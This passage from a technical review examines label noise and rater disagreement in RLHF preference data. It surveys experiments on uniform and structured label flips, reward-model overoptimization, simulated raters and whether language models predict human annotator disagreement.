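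*LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot responses with advertisements placed in different ways. Preferences estimated from two random halves of the data matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97, so random individual errors had largely averaged out. This test can't detect a bias that every rater shares, because the bias would appear in both halves.

Researchers usually detect errors that raters share by comparing labels with something independent of the raters, such as a fact or a known feature of the response. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews one well-documented example. Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's stated views.

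Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that a rater's state while working could also affect the labels. They argue that long exposure to distressing material or heavy workloads could change what raters reward, for instance by making emotionally validating answers more attractive. These effects would bias the labels if working conditions pushed many raters in the same direction.

For example, if two responses are equally good, but raters under strain choose the more soothing one 60 percent of the time and provide 40 percent of the labels, the soothing response gets 54 percent of all labels, however many are collected. Correlation between raters also reduces how much each extra label adds. If any two labels have a correlation of 0.05, 100 labels give about as much information as 17 independent ones.

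So far the paper offers an argument and a plan for testing it, but no new data on raters. According to the paper, most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with much less from preference comparisons. Direct records of raters' workload, breaks and earlier assignments are usually unavailable, so the effect could be large or nonexistent.

### How much of the disagreement flips could represent

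Statisticians have a standard way to divide disagreement into parts. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as the result of how hard the item is, how reliable the rater is, what happened on that occasion, and how that rater reads that item. They applied a model of this kind to 500 language-inference items, where four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators reviewed the labels two months later.

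On the scale the model uses, the variance in errors was 0.55 between items, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between labeling rounds. A logistic model also has a built-in chance component with a variance of about 3.29. Items therefore account for about 14 percent of the total, annotators for 2 percent and rounds for 1 percent, which leaves 83 percent unexplained. This unexplained share is weaker evidence for random noise than it appears, because it also contains any stable disagreement between one annotator and the others about a particular item, which the model didn't estimate separately.

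Uniform flips also fit poorly because error rates appear to vary by item and by annotator. Estimates from Chew and colleagues imply an error rate of about 35 percent on items they marked as ambiguous and 6 percent on the rest. Part of that gap comes from their method, because they used the pattern of labels to decide which items were ambiguous. When they instead counted an error whenever an annotator later rejected their own label, the typical rate was about 7 percent, and annotators one standard deviation below or above that would have rates of roughly 2 or 21 percent. That spread is a rough estimate because there were only four annotators.

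These results suggest an upper limit on the rate of uniform flips in preference data. Uniform flips are equally likely on every pair, so their rate can't be higher than the error rate on the clearest pairs. That limit is about 15 percent based on the strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and 11 percent based on the easiest comparisons in the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues. The language inference figure is lower, at 6 percent, but it comes from a different task and is biased low. A uniform rate of 5 to 10 percent seems a reasonable guess for fairly careful raters, though the retest study is too small to rule out 25 percent, even for strong preferences.

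Under this guess, the share of all disagreement that comes from flips could vary widely. The experts who compared research reports disagreed with each other on 28.6 percent of judgments. Uniform flips at a rate of 5 percent would by themselves produce 9.5 percent disagreement, a third of that total. At 10 percent they would produce 18 percent, nearly two thirds. The rest would have to come from close pairs, differences of taste and the other patterns that flips leave out. A rate of 25 percent would produce more disagreement than these experts showed in total.

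A more precise answer would require several people to judge the same pairs and then judge some of them again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add only $250 to a $5,000 project. An individual annotator's 15 or 20 repeats would be too few to detect much besides obvious guessing, but all 500 together would measure average self-agreement to within about 4 percentage points.

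## Training experiments that vary the presence and kind of label noise

Human disagreement varies across pairs and people, but a simulator that spreads it evenly could still be good enough for studying training methods. That depends on how noisy labels affect a trained model, which several teams have tested by adding controlled amounts of noise. Their experiments show fairly clearly that overoptimization can occur without noisy labels. It is much less clear whether the kind of noise matters, partly because most experiments that compare kinds don't trace an optimization curve.

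### Overoptimization with clean labels

In the first systematic study of overoptimization, Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw gold scores rise and then fall without any label noise. They had also tried sampling the labels, presumably with odds set by the gold model's confidence, which would have made the noise item-dependent. Sampling gave noisier results, so they kept the clean labels.

Their results also suggest that flipped labels could cause a decline the same way that using fewer parameters or fewer comparisons does, by making the reward model worse. They hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss (the average loss on held-out comparisons) would withstand optimization equally well, whether the loss came from a small model or a small dataset. The data weakly supported this. The explanation for flips assumes that the same is true of losses caused by flipped labels.

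*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* found the same thing with newer models. It used a gold model to relabel 30,000 comparisons with no added noise. It trained reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized Alpaca-7B against each of them. With most of the five standard methods it tested, gold reward fell while the reward-model score kept rising.

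The paper gives some direct evidence that unfamiliar responses cause the reward model's errors. The team sorted the responses from a PPO run by whether they contained any token that would be very improbable in the reward model's training data. Responses with such tokens became more common as training went on. When all the tokens were familiar, the reward model agreed with the gold model about 76 percent of the time on which of two responses was better. Otherwise it agreed only 58 percent of the time. Two repeat runs gave similar gaps (72 against 62 percent, and 75 against 59). None of these runs used flipped labels, so flips can't have caused the errors.

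The same team also ran PPO against a 7B reward model trained on the original UltraFeedback labels, with GPT-4o as the judge. The policy won 51 percent of comparisons with the starting model after 79 steps and 47 percent after 158. The drop is small, but AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 version, also without label flips, showed no decline. One difference is that AlpacaFarm used the same GPT-4 prompt as annotator and judge. A judge whose preferences differ from the annotator's can penalize a policy for learning the annotator's preferences too well, even if the labels are perfectly consistent.

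### The same experiment at 0, 25 and 35 percent noise

Coste and colleagues provide the closest check on AlpacaFarm's ablation because they ran the same training process with and without flipped labels. Their gold model was the 7B reward model that the AlpacaFarm team had trained on human preferences. They used it to label pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, then flipped 0, 25 or 35 percent of the labels. Their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500 (a KL divergence of 8.4), while AlpacaFarm went up to n = 1,024 (5.9).

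At each setting they trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training examples. With clean labels and 44 million parameters, some of the five overoptimized under best-of-n and at least one did not. The model with the highest validation loss was among those that did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. This is weak evidence against the idea that validation loss predicts robustness, though the losses were close together.

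Coste and colleagues were mainly testing ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. They tried three ways of combining the five:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores

None of the three ensemble methods overoptimized under best-of-n with clean labels. When 25 percent of the labels were flipped, the mean overoptimized, but the two cautious versions still did not. Averaging reduces one model's error but doesn't remove it. If one of five models overrates a response by 10 points, the mean still overrates it by 2, and a search through 12,500 responses can find one that wins because of this error. Flips apparently made such errors larger or more common. During PPO, the variance among the five models also started much higher with flips than without, even though all five had learned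 from the same flipped labels.

The mean's decline did little harm, however. At n = 12,500 with 25 percent flips, responses chosen by the mean beat those chosen by a single reward model 57.8 percent of the time. The cautious versions won 58.3 and 58.2 percent of the time, which is within the spread among the five single models. Noise did change PPO's tuning considerably. For the mean, the best penalty for moving away from the starting policy was 0.01 with clean labels and 0.1 with flips.

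### Why AlpacaFarm's clean curves kept rising

These results don't necessarily contradict AlpacaFarm, where win rates fell only when the team flipped labels, because the two experiments searched different ranges with very different reward models. AlpacaFarm's reward models were as large as the one Coste and colleagues treated as the truth, and larger reward models overoptimize less. With a 7B reward model trained on clean labels, win rates could easily start to fall only after n = 1,024, or fall with one random seed and not with another.

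Coste and colleagues flipped 25 percent of the labels when they set out to reproduce the curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They did this "to highlight overoptimization", which was hard to observe with the amount of best-of-n sampling they could run. They cite AlpacaFarm's ablation as consistent with this. Their main text gives a second reason for the flips, which is to simulate human disagreement.

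AlpacaFarm's ablation is therefore good evidence that label flips make a decline easier to see at modest n, but not that overoptimization requires flips or that a simulator without them misses something about people.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* also includes a test with 15 percent label noise, using the 1.1B reward model. Every method ended with a lower gold reward than it had with clean labels. The paper's own method, which penalizes tokens that the reward model's training data would make very improbable, still avoided a decline. This fits the view that noise makes an existing problem worse. (The paper lists Gao, Schulman and Hilton among the studies that train on noisy labels, which is a mistake, but one that shows how standard the practice has become.)

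### What random flips change in a reward model

Reward models are usually tested on their accuracy on held-out pairs, which random flips barely affect. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy held steady until a large share of the labels had been flipped, but the model's confidence changed much sooner. With UltraFeedback, the calibration error (the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy) fell from 0.183 with no added noise to 0.086 with 30 percent noise. The reward model had been overconfident, and the flips pulled its score gaps toward zero, as expected from the mathematics.

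Wu trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion), on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. Flipping 10 percent of the labels at random lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 0.9 points, and flipping 30 percent lowered it by 4.5. The average score gap shrank much faster, halving at a flip rate of 16 percent for DeBERTa and 33 percent for Gemma-2, according to Wu's fitted curves.

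One of Wu's less prominent results may matter more for overoptimization. The correlation between a response's length and its DeBERTa score rose from 0.16 with no added flips to 0.29 with 30 percent. Since flips can't add a preference for length to the labels, the model probably still learns length, which is easy to learn, but misses subtler signs of quality. If so, uniform flips would bias the reward model toward longer responses, and a policy could exploit that bias. This result comes from one small model on one dataset, but it is the most direct evidence so far of how uniform flips could make a decline worse.

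Wu also tested best-of-n selection. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small language model, generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Reward models trained with different flip rates selected among them, and the reward model trained with no added flips scored the selections. Best-of-64 raised that score by 0.335 when the selecting model was trained with no added flips, and by almost nothing when it was trained with 50 percent flips, which leave no information in the labels. Each reward model's own scores rose with n regardless of its flip rate.

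Wu describes this as an illusion of optimization that mirrors overoptimization. It isn't quite the same failure, because the judge's score stopped improving but did not fall. The design also made a decline unlikely at zero flips, since the reward model was then judged by itself or a near copy. And n = 64 is early, since best-of-n was still doing well at that point in AlpacaFarm's human data.

The labels with "no added flips" also contained many errors. Wu estimates that HH-RLHF already had 10 to 15 percent noise, based on 63 percent agreement between its raters and researchers. Under the earlier conversion formula, however, 63 percent agreement implies an error rate of about 25 percent. Flipping 30 percent of the labels would then raise the total error rate to about 40 percent. The flip rates in this experiment are therefore best read as noise added to an unknown starting level.

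### Three kinds of noise at the same rate

None of these experiments separates the amount of noise from its kind. Gao, Alon and Metzler did so by generating wrong labels in three ways and adjusting each to the same overall rate. Write Δ for the amount by which the gold score of the better response exceeds that of the worse one. The probability that the better response wins the label is then:

| Kind of noise | Probability of a correct label |
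| --- | --- |
| Uniform | 1 − ε |
| Margin-dependent | 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/γ)) |
| Gaussian | Φ(Δ / (δ√2)) |

Here γ controls how random the margin-dependent labels are. On the dialogue task, a 25 percent noise rate required γ = 0.75. At that setting, a pair with a gold-score gap of 0.5 gets the wrong label 34 percent of the time, and a pair with a gap of 3 only 2 percent. In the Gaussian version, each response's gold score gets its own random error with standard deviation δ before the comparison, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

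The gold model was T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, and the policy was T5-Large, with 770 million. The policy was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The tasks were Reddit post summarization and helpful dialogue. Noise rates ranged from 5 to 50 percent, and each experiment was repeated 5 to 10 times. The outcome was the share of test prompts on which the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's.

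The three kinds of noise did similar harm, with no significant difference between them at the same rate. Below 30 percent noise, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still beat the starting model at 45 percent noise but lost to it at 50 percent. Gao, Alon and Metzler conclude that performance depends on the rate of noise rather than its kind.

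This is the best evidence that uniform flips can adequately replace more realistic noise, but it is weaker than it looks because the experiment effectively compares two kinds of noise, not three. Logistic and normal curves have almost the same shape, so the margin-dependent and Gaussian versions make errors on the same pairs. In the published settings, δ is between 1.6 and 1.8 times γ on both tasks at every rate below 50 percent, as one would expect if the two formulas were rescaled copies of each other.

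A simple calculation also suggests that uniform flips do more damage than Gaussian noise with the same error rate. Suppose the true gaps are normally distributed and a learner follows the average direction of the labels, weighting each pair by its gap. Uniform flips at 25 percent remove half of that signal. Gaussian noise with the same error rate removes only 29 percent, because the mistakes fall on pairs where the responses hardly differ. That makes 25 percent Gaussian noise about as harmful as 15 percent uniform flips. At the same 25 percent error rate, one label with Gaussian noise is about as useful as two with uniform flips.

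An advantage of that size would be hard to see in these experiments. Raising the noise from 15 to 25 percent lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, and the datasets were large. If the team used every training prompt for the summaries, four pairs per prompt would give about 370,000 comparisons, which is plenty to average out either kind of noise. AlpacaFarm had only 10,000 comparisons, so a factor of two could matter much more there.

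### The kind of noise changes which remedies work

To reduce the harm from label noise, Gao, Alon and Metzler dropped every pair on which the gold model was less than 80 percent confident and trained on the rest. The effect depended strongly on the kind of noise. When the noise was margin-dependent or Gaussian, filtering improved the policy at all noise rates and on both tasks, even though it removed more than half the data. It did not help with uniform flips.

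An 80 percent confidence threshold removes pairs with a gap below 1.39. In the dialogue task at 25 percent margin-dependent noise, each remaining pair has at most a 14 percent chance of a wrong label. With uniform flips, the threshold leaves fewer labels, and a quarter of them are still wrong.

The filter relied on the gold model's scores, which nobody has for human preferences, so it would help less in practice. The result still matters for AlpacaFarm, because researchers use such simulators mainly to choose among methods. Someone who tested this filter on uniformly flipped labels would reject it, although it could work on human labels whose errors are concentrated on close pairs. Even if simulated noise harms an ordinary training run as much as human noise does, the simulator may still rank methods incorrectly, especially methods designed to deal with noise.

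### Reversing the clearest or the closest pairs

Wu's second experiment seems to lead to the opposite conclusion about harm. In addition to random flips, Wu reversed every label on the 30 percent of pairs with the largest score gaps, or on the 30 percent with the smallest. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both DeBERTa and Gemma, while reversing the clearest pairs left it largely intact. The DeBERTa model trained with the closest pairs reversed ranked 40 percent of test pairs differently from the one trained without flips, compared with 44 percent for 50 percent random flips. Wu concludes that noise concentrated on ambiguous pairs is far more damaging than uniform noise.

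When people label a close pair, their labels split almost evenly, whereas Wu's procedure makes every label go against the original choice, as if all raters shared the same error. For indecision alone to produce 30 percent wrong labels, raters would have to choose at random on 60 percent of all pairs.

If the original labels were coin tosses, reversing them should do no harm, because they would still be random. The damage implies that the original labels on these close pairs contained a lot of information. The reward model may have scored the two responses in each pair similarly even though people clearly preferred one.

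The result is surprising even for systematic errors. The calculation used above, with normally distributed gaps, can also estimate how much signal survives each kind of error:

| How 30 percent of labels come to be wrong | Signal left, by calculation | Test pairs ranked differently in Wu's experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips on all pairs | 40% | 20% |
| Coin tosses on the closest 60 percent of pairs | 70% | not tested |
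| Every label reversed on the closest 30 percent | 86% | 40% |
| Every label reversed on the clearest 30 percent | −17% | 23% |

A negative number means that the labels favor the worse response on balance. By this calculation, reversing the clearest pairs should do serious harm and reversing the closest should hardly matter, but Wu found the opposite. This may be because a neural reward model is more complex than a simple averaging rule. For example, the clearest pairs in HH-RLHF might mostly be of one type, such as responses to dangerous requests, and the model might learn a wrong rule for that type while still judging the rest well. The two conditions could also have been swapped by accident, though nothing else in the paper suggests this. Wu doesn't explain how the margins were measured, which makes the result difficult to interpret.

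*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20 percent of human-labeled pairs with the lowest preference strength made the reward model worse on the test set, and that flipping their labels made it better. If those labels had been random, flipping them would have changed nothing, so most of them must have been wrong by the standard of the test set, and the paper calls them incorrect. This doesn't show that people make systematic errors on those pairs, because random slips on clear pairs would also end up in a group selected for conflicting with what reward models had learned. The result is therefore consistent with uniform flips as well as with other patterns.

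### Noise in graded preferences

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of noise in graded labels. They trained Llama-3.1-8B reward models on HelpSteer2, which has seven levels from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better), after corrupting 25 to 100 percent of the labels. Their method learns where the boundaries between the levels fall. What they call systematic shift noise moves a corrupted label by one level. Random noise replaces it with any of the seven levels with equal probability.

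| Labels corrupted | RewardBench accuracy, one-level shift | RewardBench accuracy, random level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

On RM-Bench, an accuracy test for reward models, models trained on clean labels scored 65.4 percent. Those trained on shifted labels scored between 64.7 and 67.3 percent, and those trained on random labels scored 45.2 percent.

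Random noise clearly hurt more than "systematic shift", but that name is misleading. Each label it corrupts moves up or down with equal probability, so the noise has no overall direction. It never reverses a preference, since a label of +1 can become 0 or +2 but not −1. A real systematic error might push every label one level toward the longer response, which Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test. Their learned boundaries probably couldn't correct for that error, because the shift would depend on which response was longer.

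Random replacement reverses fewer preferences than the percentage of corrupted labels suggests. A random level falls on the wrong side three times in seven and on a tie once in seven. Corrupting half the labels therefore reverses about 21 percent of the preferences and turns 7 percent into ties, a flip rate of about 23 percent among the definite choices. At this noise level, which is roughly AlpacaFarm's, accuracy fell by 8.6 points on RewardBench and 2.5 points on RM-Bench. Differences of two or three points may be due to chance, since shifting every label gave a higher score than shifting three quarters of them.

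### Why the answers differ

The three studies that compare kinds of noise changed different things and measured different outcomes:

| Study | Effect on the better response | Outcome | Standard of truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | Still the favorite on every pair | Win rate after DPO | The gold model that made the labels |
| Wu, targeted reversals | Loses its advantage on every chosen pair | Score gaps, accuracy, agreement with the clean model | Human labels and a model trained on them |
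| Afsharrad and colleagues, shifts | Never loses to the worse one | Accuracy on two benchmarks | Benchmark answers |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, random levels | Still the favorite until all labels are random | Accuracy on two benchmarks | Benchmark answers |

Separating random errors from systematic ones resolves much of the apparent conflict between these results. Under all three kinds of noise used by Gao, Alon and Metzler, the better response is still more likely to be preferred on every pair. A large dataset can therefore average out the errors, so it makes sense that the three kinds did similar harm. Afsharrad and colleagues' shifts do almost no harm because they never change the winner. Wu's targeted reversals change which response is more likely to be preferred on the chosen pairs, and more data cannot correct this. The large difference between Wu's two targeted conditions remains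 unexplained.

The choice of outcome measure matters just as much. The simulation by Gui and colleagues showed that accuracy can miss a decline under best-of-n. A win rate after DPO gives only one point per training run, so it can't show when quality peaks. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that different kinds of noise did similar harm, but the best stopping points for them could still be quite different.

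Uniform flips might exaggerate overoptimization compared with human-like noise at the same rate. They mark a rambling, plainly bad response as better than a good one far more often than margin-dependent noise does, so the reward model would be more likely to overrate some of the odd responses that best-of-n favors. This is a guess that an experiment could test.

These studies can compare random errors with one another, but none can measure the effect of a mistake that nearly all raters make. When a gold model both makes the labels and scores the results, a label counts as wrong only if it disagrees with that model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this the main limitation of their own work, because labels can also differ from what people intend. Using existing human labels as the standard has the same problem, since a preference for longer answers that all raters share counts as correct.

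### The missing experiment

Aouad and colleagues come closest to testing realistic noise across a range of training conditions. They compared their noisy Bradley–Terry labels with clean ones, keeping the starting model, the comparisons and the evaluation data the same. The square-root-of-a-logarithm scaling trend they had predicted appeared with both sets of labels, though a little less cleanly with noise. Their theory suggests that the trend takes more comparisons to emerge when labels are noisy. But they based the noise on the gold model's score gaps, not on measurements of people, and they did not test uniform flips at the same 33.6 percent rate.

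No published study seems to have fitted structured noise to repeated human labels and then followed the resulting reward models through the whole rise and fall. One may exist but be hard to find, since papers on noisy preferences use many names for the same ideas. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) says that preference data typically contain noise that varies with the item, and that learning from it is still an open challenge.

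A first version need not take very much compute. Coste and colleagues estimate that generating 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so the same responses and gold scores could be reused for every kind of noise. Each new condition would need only new reward models and their scores for those responses. It would need several reward models, though, because some of the ones Coste and colleagues trained on clean labels showed a decline and others did not.

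## Simulated raters with item, rater and shared effects

A researcher who wants a simulator with more structure than uniform flips has to specify which pairs are hard, how raters differ and which mistakes they share. Several published simulators include one or two of these. Their designers mostly chose the settings by hand, so the simulated disagreement can have a realistic form without matching that of any actual group of people.

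### Scripted teachers for robots

The most explicit set of rules comes from robotics. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for training simulated robots from preferences between short clips of their behavior. A script called a teacher compares the clips with access to the true reward at every time step, and the researchers deliberately add errors.

A clip with H time steps gets the score

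S = Σ γ^(H−t) · r(t), summed over t = 1 to H

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, which is at most 1, gives earlier steps less weight. The probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[S₁ − S₂]))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an added constant β. When β is zero the choice is random, and when β is very large the higher score always wins. After the choice, the script reverses it with probability ε. Before applying the formula, the teacher gives no answer if neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold, δ_skip, and declares a tie if the totals differ by less than another threshold, δ_equal.

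Lee and colleagues tested six teachers, five of which depart from perfect rationality in one way each:

| Teacher | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Chooses at random with the probability above, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Picks the better clip, then reverses 10 percent of choices |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the clips are close |
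| Myopic | Discounts earlier steps, with γ = 0.9 |

The Mistake teacher flips each label with 10 percent probability, while the Stoc teacher's error rate depends on the item. The Myopic teacher's errors aren't random. It counts a reward 20 steps before the end of a clip at only 12 percent of its value. If one clip earns 10 points at that moment and the other earns 5 points at the last step, the Myopic teacher scores them 1.2 and 5 and picks the worse clip. Every copy of this teacher would make the same error every time, so a majority vote wouldn't correct it.

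Lee and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On harder tasks, such as walking on four legs, Skip and Equal gave better results than Oracle. A rater who admits that a pair is close therefore seems to provide useful information. AlpacaFarm's team suppressed answers of this kind from ChatGPT. The results can't show whether Mistake or Stoc errors do more harm, because β = 1 and ε = 0.1 may not produce the same number of wrong labels.

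None of these settings comes from human data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a single teacher may not model real behavior exactly, and they suggest combining several departures from rationality. A combined teacher would still represent only one kind of person unless its copies had different settings.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

In robot tasks, a script can look up the difference in reward between two clips. For chatbot responses, experimenters have to estimate that difference before they can make label flips more common on close pairs. Gao, Alon and Metzler used a gold reward model to estimate it in their experiments.

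People could supply it too, but they are poor at putting numbers on the strength of a preference. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, point out that raters who agree on the winner may still assign inconsistent scores. They suggest asking which of two preferences is stronger. If a rater considers the preference for A over B stronger than the preference for C over D, then

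r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D)

With enough of these judgments, a researcher could rank pairs from obvious to close and set the flip rates accordingly.

Chittepu and colleagues used the idea to train better models, not to simulate raters, and their gaps don't measure human disagreement. In the main experiments, each gap is the difference between two UltraFeedback scores, which language models assigned. The judgments about which preference is stronger follow these gaps exactly, even when two gaps are nearly equal and people would presumably be least reliable. A flip rate based on such gaps would be high for pairs that language models score as close, which may not be the pairs people disagree on.

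One of their results also depends on weak preferences being reliable. When they represented every pair equally in the training comparisons, accuracy on test labels rose about 8 points above the best baseline. The model got more of the weak preferences right but fewer of the strong ones. If weak human preferences are mostly noise, that gain could easily shrink.

Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from features of the responses:

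ε = 1 / (1 + exp(−[w₀ + w · h]))

The list h contains six numbers: the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the language model, and rewards. The log-probabilities stand in for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Xu and colleagues reason that people make more mistakes on text that is long or hard to follow.

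The reward feature changes the labels less than one might expect from the flip rates. Suppose w₀ is −1.1, the reward difference has a weight of −1, and the other weights are zero. The flip rate is then 25 percent for two equally good responses and 4 percent when their rewards differ by two points. But this model applies flips after a Bradley–Terry choice, which is already 50/50 for equally good responses, so flipping it doesn't change the probabilities. At a gap of one point, the flips lower the better response's chance of being preferred from 73 to 68 percent, and at two points from 88 to 85 percent. A uniform flip rate of 25 percent would lower the chance at two points to 69 percent.

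The six features also stay the same if the two responses swap places, so the flip rate can't depend on whether the better response is the longer one. Suppose raters choose wrongly on 30 percent of pairs when the shorter response is better, but on only 5 percent when the longer one is. If the two kinds of pair are equally common and otherwise alike, the model would assign both a flip rate of 17.5 percent, and the simulated errors would not favor long answers as the raters' errors do.

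The method learns its weights while it trains the policy, using one recorded label per pair. One label isn't enough to distinguish a rater's mistake from a minority preference. If the estimated flip rate goes above 50 percent, training can push the policy toward the response that the rater rejected. This may be useful for cleaning data, but it is a poor basis for a simulator unless someone also compares the estimated rates with repeated human labels.

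### Personal biases and shared wrong answers

Omar and colleagues simulated both rater-specific and shared effects to see whether their statistical test still worked. The simulated task is classification, not preferences, and each item has four possible labels, one of which is correct. An annotator who errs draws a label from the general distribution π, so the label can still be correct by chance.

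To give annotator j a personal bias, Omar and colleagues replace π with

(π + 2d_j) / 3

where d_j is that annotator's own distribution over the four labels. The biases of different annotators are related but not identical. For shared error, they choose one wrong label per item as a distractor. An annotator who errs picks the distractor half of the time and otherwise draws from π. If the four labels are equally common, two annotators who both err give the same label 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent without the distractor.

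Neither device carries over directly to comparisons of two responses. The labels are then "first" and "second", so a bias toward one of them is a habit of favoring a position on the screen and has nothing to do with taste. The distractor on every pair is simply the worse response, so the errors turn back into uniform flips. (The flip rate would be three quarters of the error probability if both labels were equally common.)

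For preferences, shared error has to mean that raters pick the worse response in the same pairs, such as those where it is longer. A rater's personal taste likewise has to depend on some feature of the responses.

Omar and colleagues chose the sizes of these biases themselves. Their test worked in both simulations, but they note that it can't detect errors a language model shares with the human annotators.

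### Imitating one annotator at a time

A more direct approach is to train a separate model on each person's past labels. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, using two datasets with four annotators each. In one, annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, they rated how closely related two texts are, from −5 to 5. Both datasets include the annotators' written explanations for every answer, but neither contains preferences.

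Chen and colleagues compared several ways of imitating an annotator. The results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were:

| Method | Same label, sentence task | Same score, rating task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt without the annotator's history | 47% | 29% |
| Prompt with 50 past answers and a written profile | 55% | 42% |
| Separate fine-tuning for each annotator | 64% | 45% |
| Fine-tuning plus contrast with other annotators | 63% | 46% |

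The last method trains the model to prefer the target annotator's answer to another annotator's answer on the same item. In the sentence task, both answers have the same label, so the model mostly learns how the target annotator explains a decision. This training made the imitations easier to recognize but left label accuracy about the same.

The kappas between annotators in the sentence task ranged from 0.31 to 0.41. That would mean 54 to 61 percent agreement if people used the three labels equally often, and somewhat more otherwise. The trained model, at 64 percent, may therefore predict a person's label only slightly better than another annotator's label would.

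The annotators did have stable habits. A classifier identified who wrote a single answer 56.5 percent of the time (chance would be 25 percent), and 96 percent of the time when it averaged 50 answers. But those answers included explanations, and a simulated preference annotator only needs to provide a choice. Chew and colleagues, who probably used the same sentence data, traced only about 2 percent of the variance in errors to annotators. People may explain their answers in distinctive ways but still make errors at similar rates.

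Nobody seems to have shown that this kind of imitation works for preferences. It would need hundreds of labels from each person, and a new rater would have no history to learn from.

### Whether language models disagree where people do

Label flips might be unnecessary if language models already disagreed about the same items as people. AlpacaFarm used a pool of 13 simulated annotators that disagreed with one another on some pairs, but didn't check whether these were the pairs the crowdworkers disagreed on.

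*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) made that check for classification by repeating 14 yes-or-no tasks from political science, with 100 texts each. The three authors and 13 language models each labeled every text independently. In the seven tasks where the authors agreed most, two randomly chosen models disagreed on about 7.5 percent of the texts the authors labeled unanimously and 25 percent of the texts on which they split. The gap was nearly the same in the other seven tasks (8.5 against 24 percent). Uniform flips would produce the same disagreement rate on both kinds of text.

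The models still agreed with one another more than people did on the difficult texts. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree, which is a rate of 67 percent, compared with 25 percent for the models. Selecting the split texts exaggerates human disagreement, since some splits are due to chance, but the gap is large.

Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues wrote a clearer codebook, which raised human agreement from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Preference labeling guidelines tend to be much vaguer than a codebook. A simulator fitted to labels collected under one set of guidelines might therefore need refitting for another.

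For preferences, the best evidence comes from Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*. They told language models with 8 to 671 billion parameters to estimate what share of annotators would choose a given label. If the share is p, the variance of the labels is p(1 − p), which is highest when people are evenly split. They then measured the correlation between predicted and actual variance, and did the same for two much smaller models fine-tuned on human labels:

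| Dataset | Task | Best language model | Best fine-tuned small model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | Preference | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | Classification | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GoEmotions, positive | Classification | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| GoEmotions, negative | Classification | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| GoEmotions, ambiguous | Classification | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The correlation of 0.23 for preferences looks low, but it is unclear how much higher it could be. HelpSteer2 has at most five raters per pair, so the observed variance is a rough estimate. Suppose people are evenly split on half of the pairs and, on the other half, 30 percent prefer the less popular response. Predictions based on these exact shares would have a correlation of only 0.21 with the variance of five raters' votes. If only 5 percent preferred the less popular response on the second half, the correlation would be 0.77. The low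 correlation could therefore mean that the language models predict disagreement badly, or that pairs in HelpSteer2 don't differ much in how divisive they are.

In a second, less ambiguous test, Ni and colleagues selected pairs on which between a third and half of the raters were in the minority. Always answering "50 percent" would miss the true share by at most 17 points on these pairs. The best language model missed by 18 points on average, so it did no better than this constant answer. The fine-tuned models missed by 9 to 11 points, but they may only have learned to answer close to 50 percent.

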